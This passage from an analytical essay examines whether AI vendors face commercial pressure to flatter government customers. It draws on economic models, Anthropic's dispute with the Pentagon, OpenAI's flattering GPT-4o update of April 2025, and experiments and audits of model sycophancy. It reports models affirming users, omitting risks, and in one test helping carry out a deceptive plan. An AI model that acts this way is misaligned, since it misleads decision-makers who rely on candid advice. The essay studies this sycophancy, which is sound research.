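The minister can remove the temptation by favoring the less expected answer whenever both are plausible. Under one such rule, a guess of 12 billion that passes her check wins 93% of the time. The quack then wins about 9% of the time whatever it guesses, so it gains nothing by playing safe, and the expert does best by telling the truth. The minister picks the expert 91% of the time. If her private estimate could be wrong by as much as 5 billion, she would pick the expert only 67% of the time, compared with 50% if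 she chose at random.

This supports the accuracy view because it holds even if the truth is never revealed. But it requires the judge to favour the surprising answer in a tie, and human raters may well do the opposite. The honest outcome is also only the best of several possible ones. In another, both speakers' answers carry no information and the judge picks at random.

The contest also depends on her keeping her estimate private. If she writes "about 4 billion" in her request, the quack can always give a figure close enough to pass her check. Hörner and Onuchic don't analyse that case, but a quack that knew her estimate could imitate the expert so well that she would do no better than chance.

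An established reputation can increase sycophantic errors. Suppose the minister is initially 60% confident that the incumbent vendor is better informed. If the incumbent is the quack, it will confine its guesses to the middle two-thirds of the range, because the minister already favors it and it only has to avoid looking foolish. The less trusted vendor will keep guessing across the whole range. Sycophantic errors also increase when correct answers cluster around familiar values, since a safe guess is then more often plausible.

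Hörner and Onuchic extend the result to an expert who is sometimes wrong and a quack who knows a little, as long as the quack's information is a noisier version of the expert's. Their proof doesn't cover two systems that draw on different sources, where each has information the other lacks. That may be the more common case among large AI companies. Hörner and Onuchic also leave open whether more competitors would help.

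### A forecast for next month and a judgement about deterrence

Suppose a housing minister asks how many people will apply for a new subsidy in its first four weeks. She has told reporters to expect 20,000, and the AI adviser estimates 60,000. The ministry will have the count in just over a month, well before the vendor's contract comes up for renewal. If 60,000 people do apply, a vendor whose adviser had repeated her figure would look incompetent, even to a minister who likes agreement.

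One wrong forecast proves little, since even a good forecaster's 70% predictions should fail about three times in ten. But a ministry that asks for such forecasts every month will have a dozen results within a year. It can then compare vendors on the same questions and note which vendors were right when they disagreed with the minister.

A defence minister asks whether moving a brigade to the border would deter a neighbour from attacking. If she moves it and no attack comes, the brigade may have worked, or the neighbour may never have planned to attack. If an attack does come, supporters of the move can say that the brigade was too small or arrived too late. Nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an ordinary vendor whose answers are never checked gives the expected answer exactly as often as the customer expects it to be true. If she is 80% sure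 that the brigade will deter an attack, the vendor will agree with her 80% of the time, even if an honest reading of its evidence would support her less often. Rival vendors can't expose the error, because they don't know the answer either. If the whole ministry shares her belief and likes to hear it confirmed, rivals may offer the same advice for less.

Comparing two systems could still help. An analyst who has seen unpublished intelligence about the neighbour's fuel stocks can reject an answer that conflicts with it, provided he left it out of the request. The ministry can also ask about parts of the problem that events will settle, such as whether the neighbour will send its reservists home after this month's exercise. These checks can catch errors in the evidence behind the judgement, but the vendor can still make the conclusion agreeable to the ministry.

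The minister also can't safely assume that a vendor with a good record on housing applications will be candid about war. If a company trains one model for both, honesty in one area might carry over to the other. But automatic checks cover only questions with known answers, so a model could become accurate about subsidies and agreeable about deterrence. Its record on subsidies would then make its advice on deterrence more persuasive.

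AI companies therefore gain from being candid when the buyer wants the truth more than support for her position, and when she will learn both the truth and which vendor got it wrong while that vendor still has sales to lose. If the truth will stay hidden, she needs independent knowledge that the vendor can't see, and she must be willing to prefer a surprising answer to a comfortable one. The housing forecast can meet the first set of conditions with ordinary record-keeping. The question about the brigade can't, and few ministers are likely to meet the second set without help from their own analysts.

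## The view that a company's pressure is weaker and different in kind

If the minister frowns at 10 billion, the head of the planning unit can suggest a cheaper route before he finishes his sentence. Nobody from the vendor is in the room to see her reaction. On the view that a company's pressure is weaker and different in kind, this distance matters more than how much the vendor wants the contract. A company may want to please the minister as much as her official does and still do it poorly, because it learns little about what she wants, learns it late, and can respond only by changing a model that it built mostly for other people.

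### What the vendor can see

An AI company can see least about how its model is used when the model runs on classified systems. Anthropic says that US national security agencies use its Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon deploys it, and no "kill switch". Anthropic also says it can't manipulate the model on classified military networks, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. These claims are plausible because agencies isolate such networks to keep outsiders from looking in, though Anthropic had an obvious reason to make them, since it was fighting the Pentagon's claim that it was a security risk. If the claims are true, the company would learn that a general disliked an answer on such a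 network only if somebody told its staff.

Ordinary government accounts are less isolated, but their conversations may still stay out of training. Under terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train on their chats. Those terms don't cover business or government customers (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter*, 2026). If those customers' conversations do stay out, a minister's irritation with an answer would never become part of a reward signal, and nor would her budget analyst's correction if the model left out the overruns on comparable lines.

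Suppose a vendor did collect ratings from her office. It receives a million ratings a month from all its users, 80% of them favourable, and her office supplies 200. If all 200 turned from favourable to unfavourable, the approval rate would fall by 0.02 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the rate by about 0.04 points, so nobody looking at the average would notice that a minister was angry.

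The yes-man model gives some idea of how much a poor hint weakens the pull toward her opinion. The official's hint about her figure had an error variance of 1, and he reported 6 billion when his own estimate was 10 billion. If the vendor's staff have the same estimate and the same hint of 4 billion, but the hint's variance is 18 because it comes from a sales meeting and a usage report, the hint gets a weight of 10% instead of two-thirds. Their best guess at her figure is then 9.4 billion. An analyst who used this hint only as evidence about the cost would report 9.7 billion. The wish to match her therefore lowers the figure by 0.3 billion, compared with 2 billion for the official.

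However, this calculation describes the vendor's staff, and it is the model that writes the answers. Those answers can agree with the minister even if the vendor never finds out that she used the model. Not knowing this makes it hard for the vendor to flatter her deliberately, but it doesn't remove a tendency to agree that the model already has.

Unlike a courtier's flattery, a model's general habit of agreeing would affect its answers to a junior clerk much as it affects its answers to the minister. The official has no reason to shade his estimate for the clerk. The ministry can therefore test the model's advice by having three analysts ask for the cost of the line, one hinting at 4 billion, another hinting at 12 billion, and the third giving no hint. If the answers follow the hints, the ministry has found the flattery without guessing at motives. The test would be harder to run on the head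 of the planning unit, who knows which of the three people can promote him.

### Who decides on the contract

The person who receives the advice usually doesn't decide whether to renew the contract, which gives the company a buffer that an official advising the minister lacks. Procurement officials make that decision, and they have to consider price, security, reliability and the needs of perhaps 4,000 staff, most of whom use the model to summarise documents or draft letters. The minister may never tell them that the model's advice on the railway disappointed her. Even if she does, they may be unable to justify switching to a more expensive rival on those grounds.

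A leader who cares enough can get past the buffer. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use, it used a rarely invoked supply-chain statute rather than winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. It is hard to imagine a government doing this over a cost forecast. The buffer probably protects candour about routine matters fairly well, but protects an answer that embarrasses a leader in public much less.

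### Is government money too small to matter?

In 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the company put its run rate, meaning its recent revenue projected over a full year, at $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, the agreement would equal about 1.4% of that, or 0.7% a year if the money were spread over two years.

The share has since fallen because the company has grown so fast. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026, of which $200 million would be 0.25%. Contracts with all government agencies account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

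Other customers could withdraw far more money. According to Sacra's report on Anthropic's filings, the company's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, more than eight times the Pentagon ceiling. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Enforcing its own rules therefore puts several times as much money at stake as displeasing every government agency would.

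Anthropic has given up sums of this size before. It says it lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This makes it easier to believe that a vendor would accept losing one contract, but it is weak evidence of independence from the US government, which presumably welcomed that decision.

Investors disagreed about what the quarrel with the Pentagon would cost. One fund manager told Fortune (2026) in March that he expected no real harm because it was "really just one contract". Another thought public goodwill would outweigh the lost business. Both were defending their own investment, but later revenue is broadly consistent with their view. Sacra puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Courts suspended parts of the government's action for some of that time,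 so these figures don't show what a complete and lasting ban would have done.

Anthropic's figures don't represent the whole industry, though. Mint notes that SpaceX, which now also owns the maker of the Grok models, told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business. Palantir, which packages other companies' AI models for defence and intelligence agencies, earned about 55% of its 2024 revenue from governments. A small reseller may depend even more on each government client. If it has five government clients of equal size and no others, it would lose 20% of its revenue if one left, while Anthropic would lose less than 1% if every agency left at once. The pressure to please a particular government is therefore likely to be strongest in companies that sell models trained by others.

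### Leverage beyond the contract

A government can hurt a vendor in ways that have little to do with what it buys, and this is the best reply to the argument that government contracts are small. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in court that the federal ban could cost it billions in revenue. That is at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

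Much of that exposure comes through other companies. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain measure in very broad terms. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that his words, taken literally, would have forced a supplier of chips vital to Anthropic's survival to stop dealing with it. Government lawyers later described a much narrower measure, telling a court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records. A contractor's lawyers might still advise it to drop the product in the weeks before the scope of such an order is clear.

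Export rules can act faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $127 million a day, so an order that stopped a third of its sales for five days would cost it more than the Pentagon agreement was worth.

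Such orders can also influence competitors. The cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate before shipping its next model. A vendor also has to worry about customers who want to avoid trouble. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead buyers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

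These sources all have biases. A company seeking a court order has reason to stress its losses, and a prospectus lists every danger it can because investors may sue over one it omits. The appeals court was less alarmed and described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). But the court was weighing that harm against military needs during a conflict, and a loss that a judge considers contained could still frighten a company's managers.

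So a company's revenue from a government is a poor measure of that government's leverage over it. But governments tend to use this leverage in response to conduct they can see, such as a refusal to sign, a public statement or the release of a powerful model. A low-key warning about tunnelling costs is unlikely to provoke an export order. This pressure would affect the advice only if managers decided that a blunt model also annoys the government, and then made it less blunt.

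### Careers on both sides of the contract

The people who build, sell and buy an AI adviser can have much stronger incentives than the company does. A salesman at a large vendor might handle two public-sector accounts of equal size, one of them a ministry that supplies a tiny fraction of the company's revenue but half of his commission. If the minister's office complains that the model is negative about the railway, he will want it dealt with.

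He can't retrain the model himself, and the engineers who do that have a long list of complaints from larger customers. He has a better chance of getting it changed if the vendor keeps a small team for its government version, because that team's standing depends on the same few clients. Career pressure probably affects the advice most in such teams and at resellers, where the people who hear the complaint are close to the people who can change the product.

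Some senior executives have safer jobs than others. Anthropic's seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders who resent a lost contract would find it hard to vote them out. The head of a reseller with nervous owners lacks that protection and may behave much more like the ambitious official.

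A government can also put pressure on employees directly. Anthropic's prospectus lists investigations, selective enforcement of rules and visa decisions that could affect its staff among its political risks. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports this in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico. An engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on an official's decision has a personal reason to hope his employer stays on good terms with the government.

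Employees sometimes push against a company's commercial interests. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, some resigned, and the company decided not to renew it. Skilled staff can exert this kind of pressure because they are expensive to replace and other firms want them. But the Google staff were objecting to what the military would do with the technology. Staff can organise against a contract they have read about, but they will seldom learn that a model has understated the cost of a railway by six billion.

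The ministry official who championed the purchase wants it to look like a success. Without any encouragement from the vendor, he can soften the model's answers or avoid checking them. He might survey user satisfaction, which will probably come out well, and put off the dull work of comparing last year's forecasts with what happened. Errors are then less likely to be traced to the model, which removes part of the vendor's reason to be accurate.

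### Terms of use, political tone and advice on a decision

A vendor can yield to pressure on several things, and people can easily mistake evidence that it yielded on one for evidence about the others.

*Terms of use* set out what a customer may do with the model. A company might drop a ban on using it for surveillance or choosing targets. Lawyers on both sides can read the new wording, so the government knows whether it got what it wanted. Dropping the ban need not make the model's answers more flattering. A model cleared for war planning can still report that a plan will probably fail, and it may be more useful for candid advice than one that refuses to discuss the plan.

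A company's refusal to yield on terms proves equally little about whether its model gives candid advice. A vendor can refuse to let a defence ministry use its model in autonomous weapons and still sell the ministry a model that tells planners their assumptions are sound. Its managers may have strong convictions about weapons without having thought about cost forecasts.

*Political tone* covers how a model generally describes parties, leaders and disputed subjects. A government may want it to use official names for programmes or avoid language that ministers consider hostile. A vendor can arrange this through training or standing instructions without knowing which decisions the model will later advise on. Officials can check the result by asking the model a few dozen questions, and can write tone requirements into their contract rules. A model can call the eastern line "the National Renewal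 Railway" and still estimate its cost at 10 billion.

*Advice on a particular decision* is the hardest of these for a vendor to offer as a favour. Its staff usually don't know that the minister is about to decide on the railway, what she hopes to hear, or what an honest answer would be. They also can't easily take credit for a favourable answer. If they told her they had adjusted the model to support her figure, she would know its support was worthless as evidence, though she might still value a document to show her cabinet colleagues. A general change that made the model endorse weak forecasts could also make it less useful to a bank or software company that pays far more.

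Tone and content aren't completely separate. A standing instruction never to criticise government programmes is a rule about tone, but it would also stop the model from mentioning that the last three rail lines ran over budget. Training a model to change one trait can also change another unintentionally, as happened when the Oxford researchers' warmer models became less accurate. It isn't yet known whether changing a model's political tone has a similar side effect. A ministry can investigate by asking the model the same forecasting questions before and after the vendor changes its tone, and comparing the numbers.

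## Do users reward flattery, and do companies supply it?

A company can give a minister a flattering model without knowing anything about her if it chooses which models to release by how much users like them. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, in this way in April 2025, and later published an unusually detailed account of how it happened.

### The GPT-4o update

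The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

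A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 8 points and an agreeable one 6, while a reward based on users' approval gives them 4 and 9. If a first change makes approval 15% of the total, the candid answer still scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.45. If a second change raises that share to 30%, the agreeable answer moves ahead, by 6.9 to 6.8, and training starts to favour it.

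Before release, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skill and behaviour. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users in an *A/B test*, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said this one's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' response and launched the update because users had liked it.

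The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

So users' approval drove the release of a flattering model at a company whose rules discouraged flattery. This supports the view that the pressure to flatter moves to the company, and it shows that the pressure can work even if nobody there wants a flattering model. But users also helped end the episode. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) describes a huge backlash, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend.

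A ministry couldn't count on the same correction. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many saw the change at once and could complain publicly. A flattering estimate for a rail line goes to a few offices, may be confidential, and looks like ordinary work. The April update was also crude, and a model that lowered an estimate from 10 billion to 8 billion without praising anyone would give its users much less to complain about. Complaints don't always favour candour either. That summer, they led OpenAI to restore an older, more enthusiastic model.

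### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later find out that an answer was bad. Someone who follows flattering advice about a job application may be less satisfied a month later. The minister would probably remain satisfied with her cost estimate for years, so measuring satisfaction over a longer period would still miss the error.

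OpenAI also said it would let users choose among several default personalities. That could help an analyst who wants blunt answers, but a minister's private office could choose an agreeable personality, and the company would then be supplying flattery on request.

In its fuller account, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. If it had followed that last rule in April, the testers' doubts might have stopped the update.

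Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a much later model, describes alignment tests that can block even internal use. But OpenAI introduced those tests as part of its response to the model's hacking ability. The card also includes a score for how well the model avoids encouraging emotional reliance in users under 18, which is closer to the trouble with GPT-4o. The seven-point safety summary at the front doesn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI has clearly become more willing to hold a model back over its behaviour, but a moderate tendency to agree with officials might not be enough to make it do so.

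### Mistake or design?

Lambert blames the model's flattery on a training error that OpenAI's tests were too weak to catch, and says that reinforcement learning will always improve whichever reward is easiest to satisfy. He writes that a surprising number of respected people he knows in AI instead thought that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. Staff who train models' behaviour at leading companies told him about more immediate problems, such as which sensitive requests a model should accept, and he reports that keeping users "isn't remotely on their radar".

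Those staff would have reason to say so even if it weren't true, but their account is believable. Lambert also points out that heavy use costs OpenAI money, because every answer takes computing power, although wide use is the company's biggest advantage over its rivals. The people who train the model may therefore never think about renewals or subscriptions, while those who approve a release look at a chart of how much users liked it.

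Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some users thought the offers of further help at the end of answers were meant to maximise engagement. Others tested the model. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Another pretended to be somebody else to see whether the answer changed.

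These posts are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, since the users couldn't see inside the company. We also can't tell from them how common the suspicion is, because the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy. But the posts do show that flattery has a commercial cost once people notice it, as users wrote of losing trust in the model and comparing it with rivals. However, Noshin and colleagues found that people who were isolated or in distress often sought out the affirmation.

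### What people prefer in experiments

Experiments can measure the preferences of a broader group than the people who felt strongly enough to write forum posts. The best-known evidence that people reward flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Science published in March 2026. The published version reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total, up from two experiments with 1,604 people in the 2025 draft.

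Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed what users had done, or were planning to do, 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

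In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or disapproving chatbot. Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more willing to return. In the live conversations, the affirming chatbot left them 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

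Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI than when the same reply was labelled as human, but it influenced them just as much. Writing the reply in a plain, machine-like style made no difference to its influence either. A minister who regards her AI adviser as just a tool may therefore be no safer from its flattery than one who doesn't.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Participants preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that told them they were wrong, but the experiments didn't test whether people would prefer it to one that set out both sides.

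Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, offered people something closer to that choice. In their study, 500 people talked briefly about personal matters with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then picked which they would most like to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who picked it mostly said it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

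The researchers also ran a three-week study, in which users did not tire of flattery. People with the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, and they continued to rate it as more helpful than people with the neutral chatbot rated theirs. The study's length matters because a government contract lasts much longer than one conversation, and a vendor would have less reason to supply flattery if users soon tired of it.

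### An experiment that points the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann found much less reason to worry. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating taxes and judging a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. For each decision, they said which way they leaned, then decided after talking to the ordinary chatbot, after talking to the more sycophantic one, or without AI, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues did not have.

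After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, people with opposite leanings made more similar choices on average. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, it should have moved them further apart. Without a chatbot, the two sides' average choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). With the chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth, and each side had moved towards the other by a roughly equal amount.

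The chatbot's useful information seems to have outweighed its slant, perhaps because people were less likely to have already thought of points against their own leaning. Participants also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

The more sycophantic chatbot ran on the same models, with an added instruction to help people feel confident in the side they leaned towards. It left the gap between the two sides about as wide as it was without a chatbot. The extra flattery therefore did harm by cancelling the benefit people would otherwise have got from the advice.

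Participants didn't reward the extra flattery. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could well be due to chance. But participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o. This preference for the better model fits the view that companies gain more from accuracy than from flattery.

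### How both results can hold

The experiments compared different things.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Personal conflicts | Personal matters | 30 economic and social decisions |
| Chatbots compared | Affirming or disapproving | Agreeable, neutral or challenging | Ordinary or more sycophantic, with a group that had none |
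| Measure of demand | Stated willingness to return | Choice of one to continue with | Ratings, and a choice that occasionally took effect |
| Preference | The affirming one | The agreeable one, by a majority | The ordinary one, very slightly |

The affirming chatbot in the live conversations took users' side about as often as commercial models do. People preferred it to a chatbot far less agreeable than anything on the market. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people didn't want a chatbot far more agreeable than anything on the market. Both results make sense if people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. They add that companies may have adjusted their models to match that preference.

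In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who read approval from a chatbot were more convinced that they were right than people who read criticism. Part of that difference must come from the criticism changing minds. The experiments didn't include a group that got no advice, so nobody can tell whether the approval made people's judgment worse than it would have been on their own.

The topics also differed. Someone deciding how to invest has little pride at stake and can learn from a fact he hadn't considered, whereas someone describing a quarrel is defending himself to a chatbot that has heard only his side. Political opinions probably fall in between. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard models didn't affect people's attitudes, but models explicitly instructed to flatter sometimes did.

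The minister's rail line has something of both. An ordinary chatbot might mention the cost of comparable lines even while supporting her, and she could learn a good deal from that. But she has announced the project and has to defend it, so she may read the answer more as someone describing a quarrel would.

These results suggest that a vendor gains nothing by adding more flattery but might lose some customers by removing most of the flattery already there. If so, commercial pressure should keep sycophancy fairly steady, and companies should not race to be the most agreeable.

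### Measured sycophancy in recent models

The measurements broadly fit that prediction. Among the models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared, those released since 2024 show a slight upward trend in sycophancy that could easily be chance. Even if the trend were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the flattering version in the experiment.

Sycophancy has both risen and fallen between versions of the same company's models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Anthropic has reported a small improvement, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). On the company's scale from 1 to 10, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77,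 after about 4,000 automated conversations with each. The two scales measure different things, so the scores can't show which company's models flatter less.

Anthropic's audit counts unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology. A model could get a low score and still give a calm, polite answer that omits the overruns on comparable lines. Low scores on such audits show that a company has dealt with the most obvious flattery, which is also the kind users complain about.

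Averages can also hide how much a model's answers vary with the request. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) gave four models five versions of a prompt about an intervention in dementia care and scored how critically they responded, from 0 to 7. From the first version to the last, GPT-5 fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.2 to 3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5.4 to 1.6, and Mistral Large from 6.0 to 0.2. The scores didn't fall steadily from one version to the next, but every model scored lowest on the last. On that version, Mistral Large helped to carry out the plan without mentioning the risks of deception or suggesting honest alternatives.

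This resembles government work more than a quarrel between friends does, because a professional was asking about something that would affect other people. A model that readily criticises a plan when the planning unit asks an open question about it might raise few objections when the minister's office asks for help carrying it out.

How people access a model may also affect how much it flatters them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the public chat website with the interface that other software uses to call the same model. Agencies often use models inside other software, so a sycophancy score measured on the public website may not apply to the answers officials get.

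It is also uncertain how much of this sycophancy comes from users' approval. Yang and colleagues found most of it in place before preference training. They also had three small open models pick one of two positions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and the finished models took the user's side 92% to 94% of the time. For one of them, OLMo 3, the figure rose from 82% to 93% in a final stage of training that rewarded answers a program could check and didn't use anyone's approval. A company could therefore stop collecting users' ratings and still sell a model that agrees with ministers.

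### No test with leaders

No published experiment appears to have tested sycophancy with officials, military officers or simulated heads of government as the users. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) varies how much expertise the user claims, for example presenting the user as a beginner in statistics or an experienced practitioner in biology. It doesn't test the effect of a user's power to cancel a vendor's contract or regulate its business.

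The evidence from paid participants may not apply to a head of government, most obviously because the two use advice differently. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had to talk to the chatbot for at least two and a half minutes and could earn a bonus for staying engaged and on topic. That gave the chatbot time to mention things they had missed. A prime minister may see only three lines that an aide has copied into a briefing, and the aide may well keep the supportive conclusion and drop the qualifications. She would then get the flattery without the information that outweighed it in the experiment.

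Participants also made their choices privately and could change their minds without consequence. A leader who has promised the eastern line in a speech has to explain any change of mind to her party, the press and the towns along the route. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identity or pride is involved.

It is less clear how a leader's knowledge would affect the result. Participants who initially misunderstood a task seemed to gain more from the chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance. A minister who knows little about tunnelling might learn a lot even from a flattering model. One who has spent years on the project has probably already heard the main objections, and might learn only that the model's answer supports her view.

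Leaders may also respond to flattery differently from the American adults in these studies. Decades of dealing with ambitious subordinates might make a prime minister quick to notice flattery, or so used to it that an ordinary, candid answer seems rude. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

The reduction of 0.22 standard deviations is also an average over thousands of decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot clearly brought people closer together in 10 of the 30 tasks and may have pushed them apart in one. Across a population, good advice to many people can outweigh bad advice to a few, but if a model encourages a head of government in a mistake about a war, its good advice to other people doesn't correct that mistake.

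The measures of demand carry over to governments least of all. Participants who liked a chatbot said they would use it again, and sometimes got it for one more task. A leader can protect the budget of an AI adviser she likes or have her staff replace one she dislikes, though procurement officials may resist. To study this, researchers could ask retired ministers and senior officers to defend a policy in front of colleagues, assign each a candid or an agreeable model for the next decision, and record what they decided and which model they would renew.

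## What happened when a company refused a government customer

The people in these experiments could do little to a vendor except stop using its chatbot, but a government has far more power. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused one of the United States government's contract terms, officials banned the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

The customer was the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It sets out the undisputed facts before giving her conclusions.

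### The agreement and the ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed the two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, a tiny share of the company's revenue. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

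In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, then exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his policy.

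Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

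### Why neither side gave way

Anthropic defended its restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough. It also thought Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. It objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough when a mistake could kill people. Amodei told the department that he was describing how the models fail, not second-guessing its military judgement. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

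The government's main argument, made by Hegseth and President Trump, was that the President and the officials he appoints must decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a company must not have a veto. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander under attack would probably not have time to wait for an answer.

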